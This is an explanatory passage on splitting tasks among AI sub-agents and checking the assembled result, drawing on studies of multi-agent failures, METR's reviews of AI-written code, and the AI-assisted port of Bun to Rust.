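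Some material is too long to include in a brief but might turn out to matter. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a system that replaces old messages with summaries but keeps every original. Software attaches a reference to each summary so that a sub-agent can look up the full text. In the bus example, the brief could contain one line about the town's routes and a reference to the full timetable. This keeps the brief short without making the orchestrator predict everything a worker will need. But the worker has to realise the timetable is worth opening, and Ehrlich and Blackman acknowledge they can't guarantee an agent will look up what it needs.

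### Why every piece can pass and the whole still fail

A test of one piece usually compares it with its brief. If the brief is wrong, the piece can pass and still be useless. The test also can't show that a piece is missing because nobody assigned it, or that two pieces conflict when each is fine alone.

The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of pieces. Ten pieces form 45 pairs, and 40 pieces form 780. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of a conflict, independently of the others, 40 pieces that were each correct on their own would have a 54% chance of at least one conflict (1 − 0.999^780). This is only an illustration, because real conflicts are not independent and most pairs of claims in a report are unrelated. But it shows why an orchestrator can't infer much about the whole from the fact that all 40 pieces passed their own checks.

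The assembled result needs its own test, based on the purpose of the job. For the bus report, someone could recalculate the payback time from the town's own figures, without looking at the checkers' verdicts. This takes a few minutes and addresses the question the council cares about.

OneDayAgent includes a final check of this kind. After the subtasks, a model compares the finished files with the original request and sends any serious gap back for repair. In one case, a user wanted changes to a presentation about the meaning of flowers. The first subtask collected the text and a picture, but the second failed with a file error. In the final check, the model found that the presentation was missing, and the repair step produced it.

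Zheng and colleagues tested the division and the final check separately on 104 tasks, using the same model. A judging model scored each result from 0 to 1:

| Version | Average score | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither division nor final check | 0.771 | 27.6 |
| Division only | 0.804 | 38.1 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 |

The final check improved the average score as much as dividing the work did, but it added about two minutes, compared with more than ten for division. A final check is therefore probably the better thing to try first with a working single agent. The differences are small, though, and scores like these depend on the judge. When the researchers rescored another set of results with a different judging model, the average changed by 3.1 points out of 100.

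The final check also missed many faults. With both features on, 95 of the 104 results passed the first time, but only 58 of the final results earned a perfect score, so at least 37 passed with some fault. This was partly deliberate, because the instructions told the checking model to reject a result only for serious gaps. An orchestrator that uses a check like this should treat a pass as evidence that nothing large is missing, not that every requirement has been met.

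### Code that passed its tests

Software allows a clear comparison between local tests and a judgment of the whole. Programmers often write automated tests for a small change to a large program. The program's maintainers, who will have to work with the result, then decide whether to accept the change.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two kinds of judgment. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent never saw the tests written for the human version of the code, and its own code passed them 38% of the time.

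METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and found that none was ready to use. Four had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or related problems, and one still got the main function wrong. METR estimated very roughly that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. Four changes are too few for reliable percentages. Both projects also have unusually high standards, so a less demanding project might have accepted some of the code.

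In a larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would score 50%.

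Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. Some rejections were about style or project standards. In other cases, the change did not fix the problem, or fixed it but broke something elsewhere in the program. Breaking something elsewhere is closest to the failures that come from dividing work, and a test written only for the new behaviour can easily miss it.

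The human changes in this second comparison averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier one, so small changes did not remove the gap between passing a test and fitting the whole codebase. But one agent wrote each change, and METR did not compare finer and coarser divisions of the work, so the results can't show that fine division widens the gap. The agents also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR suggests that better instructions could fix many of the faults, so the figure of one half may not hold for current models.

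Local tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that a test written for a specific change may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR found little of this in a small check of 27 problems, only one of which had a change that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted. An orchestrator should still look at a few failures as well as a few passes, because an overly strict test can make a good division of the work look bad.

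### Porting Bun, where the whole already existed

Some jobs come with a way to test the assembled result. In 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI to rewrite Bun, a collection of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. He wanted Rust partly because it automatically prevents some of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner says he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

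Rewriting an existing program in another language, known as *porting*, is unusually easy to divide. The old program shows what each part of the new one has to do, so nobody has to describe the whole from memory, and a worker that is unsure about its piece can look up the answer. Tests of the old program's behaviour can also check the assembled new one, and a conflict between two pieces is likely to show up when the program runs.

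Even so, the workers needed a shared set of decisions. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, before any coding began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in the old code, and Claude wrote up the results as a porting guide. If each agent had made those choices alone, their translations could have been correct but hard to join. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) adds that the project used trial runs and adversarial review, in which a reviewer tries to find faults in the work.

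In July 2026, Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude Code program and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. That is good evidence that the port works, but weaker evidence about whether people will find the code easy to maintain, which METR's maintainers often cared about. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and no one compared this port with one divided differently.

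The council has no earlier, correct version of its bus report, but it can still borrow part of the method. It can write down in advance the decisions a good report must let it make and a few facts that every section must agree on, such as the town's yearly mileage.

### Signs that the pieces are too small or too large

When the assembled result fails, the type of failure can suggest what to change. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of several multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups. Some failures came from how people specified the task or designed the system, such as agents ignoring instructions or repeating finished steps. Others arose between agents, such as when one withheld information another needed or failed to ask about something unclear. The rest came from stopping too early or checking the result badly.

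These categories describe what went wrong, but not always why. An agent may repeat a step because the work was divided into briefs that overlap, or for a reason unrelated to the division, such as not knowing when its work is finished.

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, reported a failure of organisation on a much larger scale. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes running hundreds of agents at once on a single project, where they wrote more than a million lines of code. At first the agents coordinated among themselves through a shared file system. According to Plushcap's summary of the post, which has the same title, this led to bottlenecks and made the agents avoid risks.

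Cursor then separated the roles. Planners and sub-planners created the tasks, and workers carried them out without having to think about the whole project any longer. Willison notes that a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.

This is compatible with the advice to explain the purpose of a job, because a worker can know what its piece is for without being responsible for coordinating everyone else. Cursor gave that responsibility to the planners and the judge, so some agents still had a view of the whole. Its workers could also manage with less context than people writing a report, because running the code exposes many conflicts.

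Cursor's account usefully describes what can go wrong, but it is weak evidence for this particular arrangement. The company changed its design as it went along and did not publish a controlled comparison. It also told Fortune (2026) that newer models are smarter and stay coherent for much longer, which could explain part of the improvement. A count of a million lines of code also doesn't measure the code's quality.

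The table lists common signs of poorly divided work. The remedies are inferences from the evidence in this and earlier sections, so they are worth trying on a small job first.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two pieces contradict each other | Too fine: the cut separated decisions that depend on each other | Give both decisions to one worker, or settle the shared one first and put it in both briefs |
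| Two workers do the same work | Too fine, or the briefs overlap | Merge the tasks, or tell each worker what the other is doing |
| Workers report many trivial problems | Too fine: each worker compares problems only within its own piece | Define "serious" by its effect on the whole job, and accept reports with no findings |
| Workers ask what the work is for | Too fine for the brief they have | Add the purpose and the intended use, and merge pieces if the explanation becomes longer than the task |
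| A worker forgets early instructions | Too coarse: its context window holds too much | Repeat the instruction where it applies, then try an earlier handoff |
| A worker skips parts or does them thinly | Too coarse: the piece contains too many separate demands | Ask for a result for every part on a list, then split off the parts it still skips |

Most of these signs have an easy remedy that doesn't require dividing the work differently. If adding one line to the brief stops the contradictions, the tasks were probably a suitable size. If the orchestrator has to keep adding lines, the two workers probably need so much of each other's context that one of them should do both tasks.

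The same job can show both kinds of signs. Suppose the workers on the bus plan contradict each other about chargers and also forget instructions about fares. Changing the number of pieces will help with one problem but may make the other worse. The town should instead change where it divides the work, separating running the buses from selling tickets.

Repeated work can also come from too many layers. A sub-agent may pass its entire task to another sub-agent, which does the same, so none of them does the work. To prevent this, Ehrlich and Blackman's system has a rule that any sub-agent that delegates must state what it is handing over and what it will still do itself. If it would keep nothing, the software rejects the request. Project managers could check the same two things before adding another layer of coordinators.

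### Testing two grains on one job

If the council expects to check many reports like the one about buses, it can test a way of dividing the work before relying on it. It could have one report checked twice, once by 40 checkers who each have one claim, and once by eight checkers who each have five related claims. In the second version, claims 12, 19 and 31 would go to the same checker, because together they determine the payback time.

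Both versions should use the same total number of tokens, including those for writing the briefs and combining the answers, so that neither does better just by using more. If the eight checkers use fewer, the council could use the remaining tokens to recheck the claims the checkers rejected. Both versions should also use the same model and equally careful briefs, so that any difference in the results doesn't come from those instead of the size of the tasks.

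The judges should see only the two final results, in the same layout and in random order, with the original request beside them. They should not know which version used more checkers. They should judge which result would better help the council decide about the buses. Counting correct verdicts would favour whichever version was better at the small tasks, and could miss the payback error.

The trial also needs a result of known quality, because a rejection by one judge is weak evidence. In METR's study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that the same projects had once accepted. The council could ask an expert to check the whole report and mix that result in with the other two. If the judges reject the expert's version too, their standard may be impossible to meet. Using at least two judges would also show how much the outcome depends on personal taste.

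It helps to choose a report with known errors, or to plant some. Some should be within a single claim, such as a wrong date, and others should be noticeable only when someone compares two claims, as with the mileage. A trial with only the first kind tends to make dividing the work finely look better than it is.

One job can reveal an obvious fault, but it can't show which of two grains is better when they perform about equally well, because equally good grains would each win half the time. If one grain won on all six of six different reports, chance would be a much less likely explanation, since that would happen only about 3% of the time with equally good grains and no ties. Running six is probably worthwhile for a decision that affects hundreds of reports.

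The judges' reasons can be more useful than their preference. For example, the eight checkers might catch the mileage error but overlook two wrong dates, while the 40 checkers do the opposite. The council can then use different task sizes within the same report, keeping the three payback claims with one checker and giving the dates to others one at a time, and run the trial again.
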